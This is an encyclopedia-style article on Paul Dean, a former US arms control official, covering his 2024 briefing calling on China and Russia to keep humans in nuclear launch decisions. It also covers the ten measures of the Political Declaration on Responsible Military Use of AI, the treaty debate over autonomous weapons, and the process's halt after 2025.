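# Paul Dean on rules for military AI and human control of nuclear weapons

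## Paul Dean's career and public record on AI

Paul Dean is an American lawyer and former arms control official who worked at the US State Department from 2003 to 2025. He is mentioned in discussions of military artificial intelligence (AI) for calling on China and Russia, on 2 May 2024, to state publicly that only a human being would ever decide to use a nuclear weapon, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. He is also mentioned for promoting the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding set of rules that the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. By the time of his May 2024 remarks, 54 states had endorsed it.

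Nearly everything Dean has said in public about AI is in one document, the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), a transcript of six questions and answers. Several of his colleagues also spoke about military AI and human control of nuclear weapons, so their statements can be mistaken for his.

### A treaty lawyer

Dean worked on treaty law before he worked on AI. He joined the State Department after clerking for a federal judge in Texas and practising at the Washington firm Covington & Burling. In 2009 and 2010, according to Sandia National Laboratories' short biography *Paul Dean*, he was in Geneva as legal adviser to the American delegation negotiating New START. The treaty capped the long-range nuclear forces the United States and Russia could deploy and let each side inspect the other's. He then became the executive branch's lead lawyer for ratification,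 which required the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

From 2011 to 2014 he headed the Treaty Office, which advises on how the United States enters into treaties and whose work includes judging whether a text binds the country. While in that post he appeared before the Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States*, a case about the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in American law. He later led the legal bureau's office for nonproliferation and arms control. From 2018 to 2021 he was legal counselor at the US embassy in The Hague, where he represented the United States before international tribunals and managed its relations with the International Criminal Court.

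Dean then moved from advising on arms control to conducting it, as Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary in the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability. The president also designated him US commissioner to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the United States and Russia dealt with the practical side of New START. Russia had stopped implementing the treaty by the May 2024 briefing, where Dean said the United States "profoundly" regretted that decision. When he left government, he was leading the bureau as Acting Assistant Secretary. Neither the Sandia biography nor the announcement from his next employer, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), mentions any work on AI in these two decades.

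The treaty background matters because Dean argued for political commitments on AI rather than a treaty. The Political Declaration is one such commitment, and the statement he wanted from China and Russia would be another.

A treaty creates obligations under international law. If a state breaks one, the other parties can demand that it comply or, if the breach is serious enough, suspend their own obligations. A new government remains bound until it formally withdraws or the treaty ends. A political commitment is a public promise that can be worded just as firmly but isn't legally binding. A government that breaks it may lose trust and damage its reputation, but it has broken no law, and its successor can drop the promise without any procedure. Political commitments are faster to make because they don't need ratification, which in the United States requires 67 votes in the Senate.

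New START shows the benefits and limits of a treaty. It had numerical ceilings, inspections and a standing commission, none of which the Political Declaration has. But Russia stopped implementing it despite being legally bound to, and it expired in February 2026. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State responsible for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that New START's text allowed no further extension after the one the Biden administration had used in 2021. He added that the treaty no longer served American interests anyway, since it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's entire arsenal.

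At the briefing, Dean described nuclear limits as "negotiated outcomes" that require a willing partner, and the AI rules as something any country could join. He did not compare the two approaches or explain why non-binding rules suited military AI.

### Dean's place in the State Department

The bureau mainly handled nuclear diplomacy, and military AI was one of its many other responsibilities. The U.S. State Department's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability* (2024), a mission statement from July of that year, describes it as leading negotiations on nuclear arms control and helping to strengthen the ban on chemical weapons. It was also to promote responsible behaviour in outer space, under the sea and in the Arctic, and with emerging military technologies, "including AI and quantum computing". The bureau also ran a crisis communication centre with more than 50 partner states.

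"Stability" was a fairly new addition to the name of the bureau, which had previously been called Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), the Arms Control Association's interview that May with the bureau's head, Mallory Stewart, describes the change as recent.

Stewart ran the bureau as assistant secretary, with Dean as senior deputy. Bonnie Jenkins, Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, oversaw their bureau and two others. Jenkins spoke publicly for the Political Declaration at its launch, which took place at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, more than a year before Dean's briefing. Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quotes her inviting all states to join in "implementing international norms" for military AI.

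Other officials also spoke about the nuclear side. Alexandra Bell, the bureau's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs, addressed a meeting in Geneva in July 2024, nearly three months after Dean's briefing, about a checklist and guardrails for new technologies in nuclear decision-making (Bell 2024, *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*). The Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports Dean's call together with Jenkins's Senate testimony of 15 May 2024 about pressing China to be more open about its nuclear forces. Reporting the two together seems right, because an official at a press briefing gives the government's position, and nobody outside the bureau can tell which of the arguments Dean worked out himself.

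### The briefing of 2 May 2024

The State Department's Asia Pacific Media Hub, which connects American officials with journalists in the region, hosted the briefing online and on the record. Dean spoke from Washington, and a moderator read out the journalists' questions. The department had advertised four subjects: military AI in the Indo-Pacific, compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, openness by the nuclear-weapon states, and ways to lower the risk of war.

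Dean opened by discussing a delegation he had just led to Singapore and Vietnam. Talks there covered rules for military AI, support for the organisation that carries out the chemical weapons ban, and nuclear arms control. He later named Singapore, South Korea and Japan as key partners on the Political Declaration, but said nothing specific about Vietnam's attitude to it.

Masakatsu Ota of the Japanese news agency Kyodo asked the first question, which was also the most direct one on AI and nuclear weapons. Ota asked whether American and Chinese officials had made progress in their talks on military AI, whether there was any prospect of controlling AI in nuclear command and control (the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces), and what might follow New START. Dean talked about the Political Declaration, noted that China had not joined it, and then turned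 to Russia and New START, but he did not address nuclear command and control.

Albert Lee of Overt Defense, in Kuala Lumpur, then asked how Washington chose which countries to approach first, and whether it mattered that a country might join the technology-sharing part of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Christopher Woody, a journalist in Bangkok, asked about AI in maritime surveillance. Dean returned to the Political Declaration in both answers. In his answer to Woody, he gave his only worked example of a rule, which was that armed forces should use an AI application only for the purpose its designers intended.

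Dean made the remark that reached the news in answer to the fourth question. Colin Clark of Breaking Defense, in Sydney, assumed that American policy requires a human to make the final decision whenever AI helps to select and attack a target. He asked whether, given the speed of cyber attacks, Washington would want a "dual-track approach" in its discussions with China. Dean said he was not sure whether Clark meant nuclear weapons, but answered as if he did. He restated the American commitment that a human being would make any decision to use a nuclear weapon, and said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. He neither confirmed nor corrected Clark's premise and did not address cyber attacks, so the briefing does not show whether he thinks a person must approve each conventional strike.

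He added that such a statement would be welcome "in a P5 context". The P5 are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They are also the only countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and they often meet as a group on nuclear questions. Three of them had already made the commitment, so Dean was asking the other two to make it. He did not mention India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons but are outside the group.

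Fauzan Malufti, a defence journalist in Jakarta, asked Dean whether any Southeast Asian government had requested American help in adopting military AI. Dean answered that the Political Declaration was about rules of behaviour, not supplying technology. Daniel Hurst of The Guardian asked what message Dean had for Australia as it considered joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Dean replied that disarmament has no shortcuts and needs negotiating partners in Moscow and Beijing.

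Four of the six answers dealt wholly or largely with the Political Declaration, but the press led with a different one, the nuclear appeal. Torode (2024) reported it for Reuters from Hong Kong the same day, in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*. The Japan Times (2024) carried the same story, and Fox News quoted the answer almost in full. As a result, most people who have heard of Dean know him for an aside he made in response to a question about cyber attacks.

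The transcript records spoken remarks, and Dean's wording is sometimes imprecise. For example, he told the journalists that the states endorsing the Political Declaration had held their first plenary meeting "last month". Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) dates that meeting to 19 and 20 March. The error is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single word he used.

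### After government

Dean joined NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, in May 2025. He is vice president in charge of its Global Nuclear Policy Program. An undated page from the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, also lists him but does not give his role.

In July 2025, about two months after Dean left, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the department and merged Dean's old bureau with its nonproliferation counterpart into a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno called the merger long overdue and told the senators that the two had often been "at odds with each other". Responsibility for AI-related threats to national security went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. DiNanno described its work as countering adversaries' use of new technologies, persuading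 other countries to take American AI security as their model, and imposing consequences on rivals that misuse AI systems. Dean's bureau had a mandate to promote responsible behaviour by states in general, while the new wording focuses on what rivals do. This is a change of purpose, but it does not by itself determine what happens to any particular agreement.

Dean's record on AI seems to end with his government service. An official with his portfolio might have spoken on the subject in two international forums. One is the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Every UN member has a seat on the committee, and the resolutions it sends to the full Assembly are non-binding recommendations to states. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that the committee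 approved one such resolution, on military AI, in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against.

The other forum is a Group of Governmental Experts that meets in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Lethal autonomous weapons systems can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states do not agree on an exact definition. If states agreed on a new protocol, it would bind those that joined it. There is no known statement by Dean on AI from either forum.

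No public work on AI by Dean has turned up from his time at NTI either. His staff page, NTI's *Paul Dean*, lists "AI & Emerging Tech" first among his areas of expertise, but the one analysis it shows is about nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose states have agreed to keep nuclear weapons out. In April 2026, NTI brought together 25 experts and officials to discuss US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons and AI, but its account of the meeting does not name Dean.

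NTI's main publications on the subject are by other people. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists five authors, not including Dean. Isabelle Williams alone wrote *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 post that urges nuclear-armed states to review their systems for the risks AI brings. Dean may well have contributed to such work within the organisation, but neither text is evidence of his views.

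## Dean's case for voluntary rules on military AI

Dean promoted the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, whose November 2023 text fits on two pages. It has an opening paragraph of general principles, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a broad definition of AI. Most of the measures are one sentence long.

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) went through the Declaration measure by measure. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon policy adviser who helped develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, was not involved in developing it. They wrote partly to promote the Declaration, so their reading is sympathetic, but they explain several odd choices of wording.

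### The ten measures

Under Measure A, which is general, states should make sure their armed forces adopt the principles and act on them, so a foreign ministry's endorsement is not enough.

Measures B, C and D concern law, supervision and bias. Under B, states should take steps to keep their use of AI within international law, especially international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies may fight. The text's example is a legal review, in which lawyers check whether a force could use a system lawfully. Steene and Jenks add procedures for reporting violations and training in the law. States should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, which the two commentators take to mean going beyond what the law already requires.

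Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of any AI whose failure would have grave consequences, whether or not it is a weapon. The measure does not cover use, which other measures address. Steene and Jenks cite the example of the United States, where senior officials review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. Under measure D, states should minimise unintended bias. It is limited to unintended bias because a force may want some bias, for instance in promotion software that favours people with language skills. The drafters chose "minimise" because nobody can eliminate all bias.

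The next three measures are about people. E sets a broad duty of care for everyone who develops, deploys or uses military AI. Under F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit how developers built a system, including its data sources and documentation. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that outsiders gain no such access, so one endorsing state cannot use F to examine another's systems. Under G, the people who use a system or approve its use should be trained well enough to know what it can and cannot do, judge its output in context, and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than the evidence warrants.

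H, I and J are about the systems themselves. A military AI system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should build it for them (H). States should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service, and if it keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded (I). States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways (J). These safeguards can be automatic. Steene and Jenks mention the self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than human monitors can.

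Six of the ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". For testing and safeguards, Steene and Jenks explain that the standard should rise with the harm a failure could cause, so targeting software needs far more scrutiny than payroll software. That is sensible, but the text sets no thresholds, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but the text sets no deadline.

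### From twelve practices to ten

The United States published the first version of the declaration alone in February 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in that version. Eight months later, the United States had still not announced any endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Palayer and Bruun (2025) attribute the revision to this lack of support.

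The number of practices fell from twelve to ten because the drafters deleted a clause on nuclear weapons and moved a practice about continued discussion into the closing commitments. The other ten remained, several with different wording.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment |
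| Audit | No particular auditor | The state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Understand the system and judge in context | The same, plus resisting automation bias |
| Protecting civilians | No separate provision | Consider how AI could improve it |
| Deactivation | Build in the ability to deactivate | One example of a suitable safeguard |
| Exports | Discuss how the practices apply to AI exports | No mention |

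The new text is stronger on automation bias and on civilians, but most of the other edits loosened it. States should now make a public endorsement and release some information about implementation, rather than publish principles. The ability to shut a system down, which the earlier text said states should engineer into their systems, is now given as an example.

The loss of "human judgment" matters most for understanding Dean's briefing. The idea remains in the opening paragraph, which places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and in the training measure. But no measure requires a person to approve each strike, so the rules Dean was asking other countries to accept did not include the requirement that Colin Clark took for granted. The drafters may have made these smaller edits to win endorsements, but that is a guess.

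Steene and Jenks report that 32 states had joined the declaration by 1 November 2023. The U.S. State Department's press release *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states besides the United States when the government formally launched the new version on 13 November.

### Why Dean thought the rules would work

Dean's case started with timing, because armed forces were only beginning to adopt AI and governments could still settle what responsible use meant. He told the journalists that "opportunities like this don't come around all that often". Governments can agree on testing and training more easily before their forces have spent money on systems that make both difficult. A senior State Department official made a similar point about poorer countries in Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash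 out ‘responsible AI’* (March 2024). Breaking Defense withheld the official's name, so the remarks cannot be attributed to Dean, though some closely resemble his.

He then argued that the rules should cover everything armed forces do with AI. Palayer and Bruun note that international discussion had focused on autonomous weapons for a decade and had only recently widened. Dean expected AI to change logistics and decision-making as well as combat, and Steene and Jenks read the Declaration as also covering finance, recruitment and promotion. The broad scope is probably the best part of Dean's case, because rules that apply only to weapons would not cover other dangerous uses of AI. A program that recommends targets to an intelligence officer is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides, but its mistakes can also kill people. Breaking Defense gives two examples of AI that helps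 officers designate targets, the American Project Maven and Israel's Gospel.

The rules have to be general to cover so much. Dean called them "meta rules", tied to no particular technology or application. A limit on one type of sensor or algorithm could be obsolete within a few years, while the duty to test a system for the job it will do applies to any system. This generality also makes the rules easy to accept and hard to enforce. Dean said, for example, that the Declaration would ensure there was "no accountability gap" in military AI. Its opening paragraph does state that military AI must be accountable, and the measures on audit and training would help investigators after an accident. But no measure settles whether the commander, the operator or the official who approved the purchase would be held accountable.

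Dean also argued that governments from every region and at every stage of adopting AI should take part, so that the rules would reflect "a genuine international consensus" and work for all of them. He told the journalists that the endorsing states included members of every UN regional group and that the United States had sought this variety.

The claim was barely true. Of the 45 states that joined the United States at the November launch, 36 were European, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Georgia and Armenia. Four were African, three were Asian, and the other two were Canada and Australia. No Latin American or Caribbean state joined at the launch, but CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, a commentary from March 2024, mentions the Dominican Republic among the newer signatories. India and most Arab states stayed out, as did China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

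Most of these states also had little part in writing the rules. The *American Journal* note traces them to ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and to similar NATO principles. Steene and Jenks also trace the measure on bias directly to the Pentagon's version. Other governments did influence the November revision, at least by declining to endorse the first draft, and the closing commitments let endorsing states refine the measures or add new ones. Dean's argument for broad authorship therefore applies better to what the group might have done later than to the text he was promoting.

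Dean also argued that AI could help armed forces obey the laws of war by improving the factual basis of their decisions. He did not explain how, but his superior, Mallory Stewart, had done so in May 2023, in remarks that *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes. Stewart said that better data analysis could give commanders a clearer picture of a battlefield, helping them avoid unintended attacks and kill fewer civilians. Stewart added that a badly designed or poorly tested system could have the opposite effect, especially if its users did not understand its limits.

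The ten measures are therefore meant to prevent accidents and also to create the conditions AI would need to spare civilians. Dean offered no case in which AI had done so. Under the measure itself, states need only "consider" such uses.

None of these arguments shows that the rules should be voluntary, since a treaty could also be general, cover every use and welcome every state. Dean's unnamed colleague addressed that point more directly, telling Breaking Defense that governments should not let their disputes over autonomous weapons hold up progress in other areas. The *American Journal* note adds that non-binding rules leave armed forces flexible and imply that existing law is adequate. Many states reject that implication and want a treaty. The strongest version of the American position is that states unwilling to accept new legal duties can still start improving how they buy, test and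 use AI, and learn which rules work as they go. These benefits depend on states changing what they do in practice.

### A surveillance system used for the wrong job

Dean applied his rule against unintended uses to maritime domain awareness, which means knowing which vessels are at sea, where they are and what they are doing. He warned of a "risk of mistake and misinterpretation" but did not explain how such an error could happen.

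Suppose a coastal state buys software to catch illegal fishing. The software compares satellite images with the signals that ships broadcast to identify themselves, and it flags any boat that has gone silent. In a fishing ground, a silent boat is quite likely to be a poacher, and a false alarm only wastes a patrol. A few years later, the navy connects the same software to its surveillance of a disputed strait. A silent vessel there might be a foreign warship, a smuggler, or a fisherman with a broken transmitter. The software cannot tell which, but it still flags the vessel as suspicious. The officer on duty, who has trusted these alerts for months, takes "suspicious" to mean "hostile" and sends a warship.

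The error begins with a change of use, so the first protection is the requirement for explicit, well-defined uses (H). The second is testing (I), which the navy would need to repeat because the software's good record with poachers in fishing grounds is no evidence of how it would perform on warships in a strait. Steene and Jenks connect the two measures, arguing that the vaguer a system's purpose, the harder it is to test and the more likely it is to produce results nobody intended. An audit of the data sources (F) could also have found that the developers used only examples of fishing boats.

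If the navy ignores all that, much depends on the officer. Dean said that operators should have specific training, including in how to recognise and resist automation bias (G). An officer with that training would ask what the alert measures and look for other evidence before acting. If the false alarms continued, the navy should be able to disconnect the software (J). Training is the only remedy for automation bias that the text mentions, and it takes effect only when the officer has a misleading alert on the screen and perhaps little time.

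The example supports Dean's argument for broad rules, because it involves no weapon that chooses its own target. It also shows that his description of the Declaration differs from its wording. Dean said that states should ensure AI applications are "always developed and used" for a specific purpose. Measure H covers defining uses and designing for them, but it does not explicitly ban reuse. A navy could responsibly define surveillance of the strait as a new use if it then tested the software and trained its officers again. The danger is that a navy might decide the new job is close enough to the old one to skip these steps, and the text leaves that decision to the navy.

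General-purpose AI makes the problem harder. A large language model can draft a supply order or summarise an intelligence report, though its developer may have had neither task in mind. The armed force that buys it would have to define and test each use. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Stewart gave ChatGPT as an example of why defining a system's job "sounds very basic" but is easy to get wrong. She pointed to lawyers whose ChatGPT-written briefs cited cases that did not exist, and warned that the risks in a military setting were "catastrophic".

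### The first plenary

The endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024 to turn the Declaration's ten general sentences into purchasing rules, tests and training courses. The State and Defense Departments organised it at the University of Maryland with one of the university's research centres. According to the university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), 161 representatives of 60 countries took part, in person or online. Breaking Defense counts 46 of those countries, including the United States, as endorsers of the Declaration and 14 as observers.

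Stewart gave the keynote on the first day and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, gave it on the second. Dean spoke about the plenary six weeks later as one of the American hosts, but there is no record of what he did there. He said its purpose was to draw up "an ambitious work plan" for carrying out the measures. He said the states would also build their shared capacity to meet their commitments, by which he meant the knowledge and procedures needed to follow the rules, not the technology itself.

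Mortelmans told Breaking Defense more bluntly that the Declaration must be "not just a piece of paper". South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands briefed the others on their own policies. Pentagon staff demonstrated the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide the department had published the previous November. Unintended bias came up repeatedly, and the University of Maryland account includes its most serious form, a system that mistakes civilians for combatants.

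The meetings were closed to the public. Stewart saw this as an advantage over the larger REAIM summits, because governments could discuss their difficulties directly with one another. The unnamed official said even the preparations had some use, because each government had to work out which of its agencies was responsible for military AI.

The delegates set up three working groups, which between them covered every measure except the general one on adoption:

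- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, took care by personnel, auditable documentation and training.
- **Oversight**, led by Austria alone, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and bias.

Mortelmans said the Americans chose the most technical group because they had the most to contribute there. Austria's part is more surprising, because it had been among the states calling for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons since at least 2018. Its government evidently saw no contradiction in working on voluntary rules as well. The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025, but the process halted that year.

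Dean gave two figures for the number of states that had endorsed the Declaration. He said that "we and now 54 partners" had endorsed it, which would make 55, but elsewhere he spoke of 54 countries, which is correct. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) reports a Pentagon official's count of 51 states in January 2024, including the United States. The total was 53 just before the plenary, and one more state joined during it. Akin Gump also gives 54, as does Breaking Defense, which counts the United States and 53 others.

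The number of countries endorsing the pledge grew slowly after that. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks put it at "almost 60 nations" that October, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). The last published total appears to be Palayer and Bruun's count of 58 at the end of December 2024, four more than when Dean spoke.

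## The case for a treaty, and what became of the voluntary process

Many governments wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons instead of voluntary rules on military AI. In February 2023, a week after the United States launched the Political Declaration in The Hague, 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a treaty at a conference in Costa Rica, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’*. By then, states had discussed these weapons in Geneva under the CCW for nine years without agreeing on a definition.

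### What treaty supporters wanted

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called for a treaty before the CCW's expert group the following month. In the organization's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she said it should ban both weapons that inherently lack "meaningful human control" and autonomous weapons that target people, and require human control over other weapons with autonomous functions.

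The Declaration contains no bans. Wareham objected that it accepted the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as armed forces followed existing law and some ethical principles. She feared it would encourage more investment in them. She said voluntary measures suit governments that oppose new law but "want to appear as though they are 'doing something.'"

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association was more sympathetic. He told Breaking Defense that the Declaration covered the right issues, and that any system of control would have to address all of them. But because nobody could enforce it, he said, a state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "feeble". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes one of the campaign's officials, who saw the Declaration as an attempt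 to undermine the effort to get a treaty.

Treaty supporters could point to precedents. CCW members agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them. When the CCW could not agree on landmines or cluster munitions, willing governments negotiated treaties outside it. Wareham argued that states could do the same for autonomous weapons in 15 months or less, in a forum that decides by vote. But the United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine or cluster munitions treaties.

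### The American answer

Dean is not known to have made any statement on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The American case from his time in office comes from a State Department spokesman in March 2023 and from a paper the United States sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024.

The spokesman said it was "not the right time" to negotiate, because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what was wrong with them. A broad definition could include an ordinary landmine, which explodes without anyone deciding that it should. China preferred a narrow one, covering only indiscriminate weapons that nobody supervises and nobody can switch off. The spokesman said negotiations that began from such different positions were likely to fail.

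American officials also worried that a treaty would restrict only the countries that obeyed it. The 2024 paper added a humanitarian argument that new bans could slow the development of precise "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that kill more civilians. The worry about cheating is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the Political Declaration.

The United States wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where all interested states take part and decide by consensus. It warned in its paper that efforts elsewhere could produce conflicting rules. Consensus also gives every member a veto, which is why Human Rights Watch wanted the talks to move elsewhere. Russia makes the same argument for the CCW as the United States. In a September 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called the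 CCW the best possible platform and said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

The best American argument is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss other dangerous uses of AI, and it matches Dean's case for broad rules. But it is a reason to have rules on those uses as well as a treaty, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was meant to complement the American proposals in Geneva.

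Those proposals did include prohibitions. The United States and six allies drafted articles against autonomous weapons that were designed to target civilians, whose attacks would always do excessive harm to civilians, or that would leave no commander or operator responsible for their attacks. The United States considered all of these weapons already unlawful and wanted states to spell out how the law applied. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban weapons that the law now allows, including those that select enemy soldiers as targets.

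### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The two sides also disagreed about what people should do when a weapon can choose its own targets. The Pentagon set out American policy in Directive 3000.09, which it updated in January 2023. Under its central rule, which the 2024 paper quotes, designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The directive also aims to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", such as accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops.

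This is different from having a human in the loop, which means a weapon cannot fire until a person decides that it should. The crew of a Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, decides whether the situation justifies switching it on. The gun can then detect, select and shoot at missiles faster than any human gunner could. The crew has exercised judgment about the use of force, but nobody has approved the individual shots. The directive permits this, so Colin Clark was wrong to assume at Dean's briefing that American policy requires a human to make the final decision.

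A human in the loop may also exercise very little judgment. The American paper describes an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve every strike a computer recommends. That operator controls the weapon but hardly decides anything. For this reason the United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control", which Wareham wanted in a treaty. The paper also cites an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly has less control, but the system prevents a crash, as he intends.

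This is a good reason to look at what operators do instead of counting approvals. But a system that saves its own pilot is a poor guide to one that chooses whom to attack. Breaking Defense notes that air defence systems with automatic modes can kill friendly pilots, as happened in 2003. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum for the human role. According to the paper, autonomous functions will likely become more appropriate than manual control in more situations as engineers improve them. The human role could therefore shrink greatly without any change to the directive.

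### The Political Declaration after 2025

The dispute over voluntary rules was about whether they survive a change of government, whether they change what armed forces do, and whether they help or delay a treaty. The evidence is clearest on the first question. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the Political Declaration process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, having produced one plenary and three working groups.

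The new administration was still proud of the American rules for military AI, though it had stopped organising other countries around them. Stopping the meetings did not amount to withdrawing from the Declaration, but the administration did not mention the Declaration in either of two statements on AI that it gave the First Committee that autumn. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, said that the country set the "global gold standard" for responsible military AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* repeated the claim and noted that the Pentagon had been the first military to adopt ethical principles for AI and a policy on autonomous weapons.

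The second statement explained a vote against a resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the First Committee approved the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but this time it voted no with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. It also opposed a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

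The administration objected that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and over American forces. It called any attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty" and said it would stifle innovation. The resolution only urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. Just Security thought the meeting might lead to a formal UN working group, so the administration had some reason to expect a longer process, but a working group would have had no power over American forces.

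The United States added that it welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN". The Political Declaration was voluntary, outside the UN and based on the Pentagon's own principles, so the objection to UN control doesn't explain why the process stopped.

It also does not explain the American position at the third REAIM summit, which was also held outside the UN, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). About 60 countries had endorsed each of the two earlier summit documents. The United States had endorsed both, and China only the first.

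The A Coruña document set out 20 non-binding principles, several of them close to the Declaration's ten measures. The principles covered human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. States were also to share information about their national oversight where this was consistent with national security.

People involved in the summit said some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements while relations between the United States and Europe were so uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable because the text was more concrete than its predecessors. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear ending up more restricted than their adversaries. If Afina is right, voluntary rules attract support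 partly because they are vague, so making them more specific loses some of that support.

A treaty might not have fared any better with the US government. An administration so hostile to international control of AI would hardly have asked the Senate to ratify one, and an unratified treaty would not have bound the United States. The advantage would have been among other countries, because those that join a treaty still owe one another its obligations if a powerful government loses interest. The other endorsers of the Declaration kept their individual promises, but no other government appears to have taken over the meetings where they were to work out how to carry them out.

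### Did the rules change what armed forces do?

There is little public evidence either way. The endorsing states worked together for only about a year before the process stopped, and they did much of that work in private.

The United States is not an encouraging example. Just Security found that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, promises "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and permits "any lawful use" of AI without further constraints. The Declaration was meant to add good practice to what the law already required. Older Pentagon policies may still require much of that practice, but the new strategy does not emphasise it.

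In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign also cites reports linking American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. These reports show that promoting voluntary rules does not guarantee a good record, but they do not establish that American forces broke one of the ten measures, or that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have covered the systems they used.

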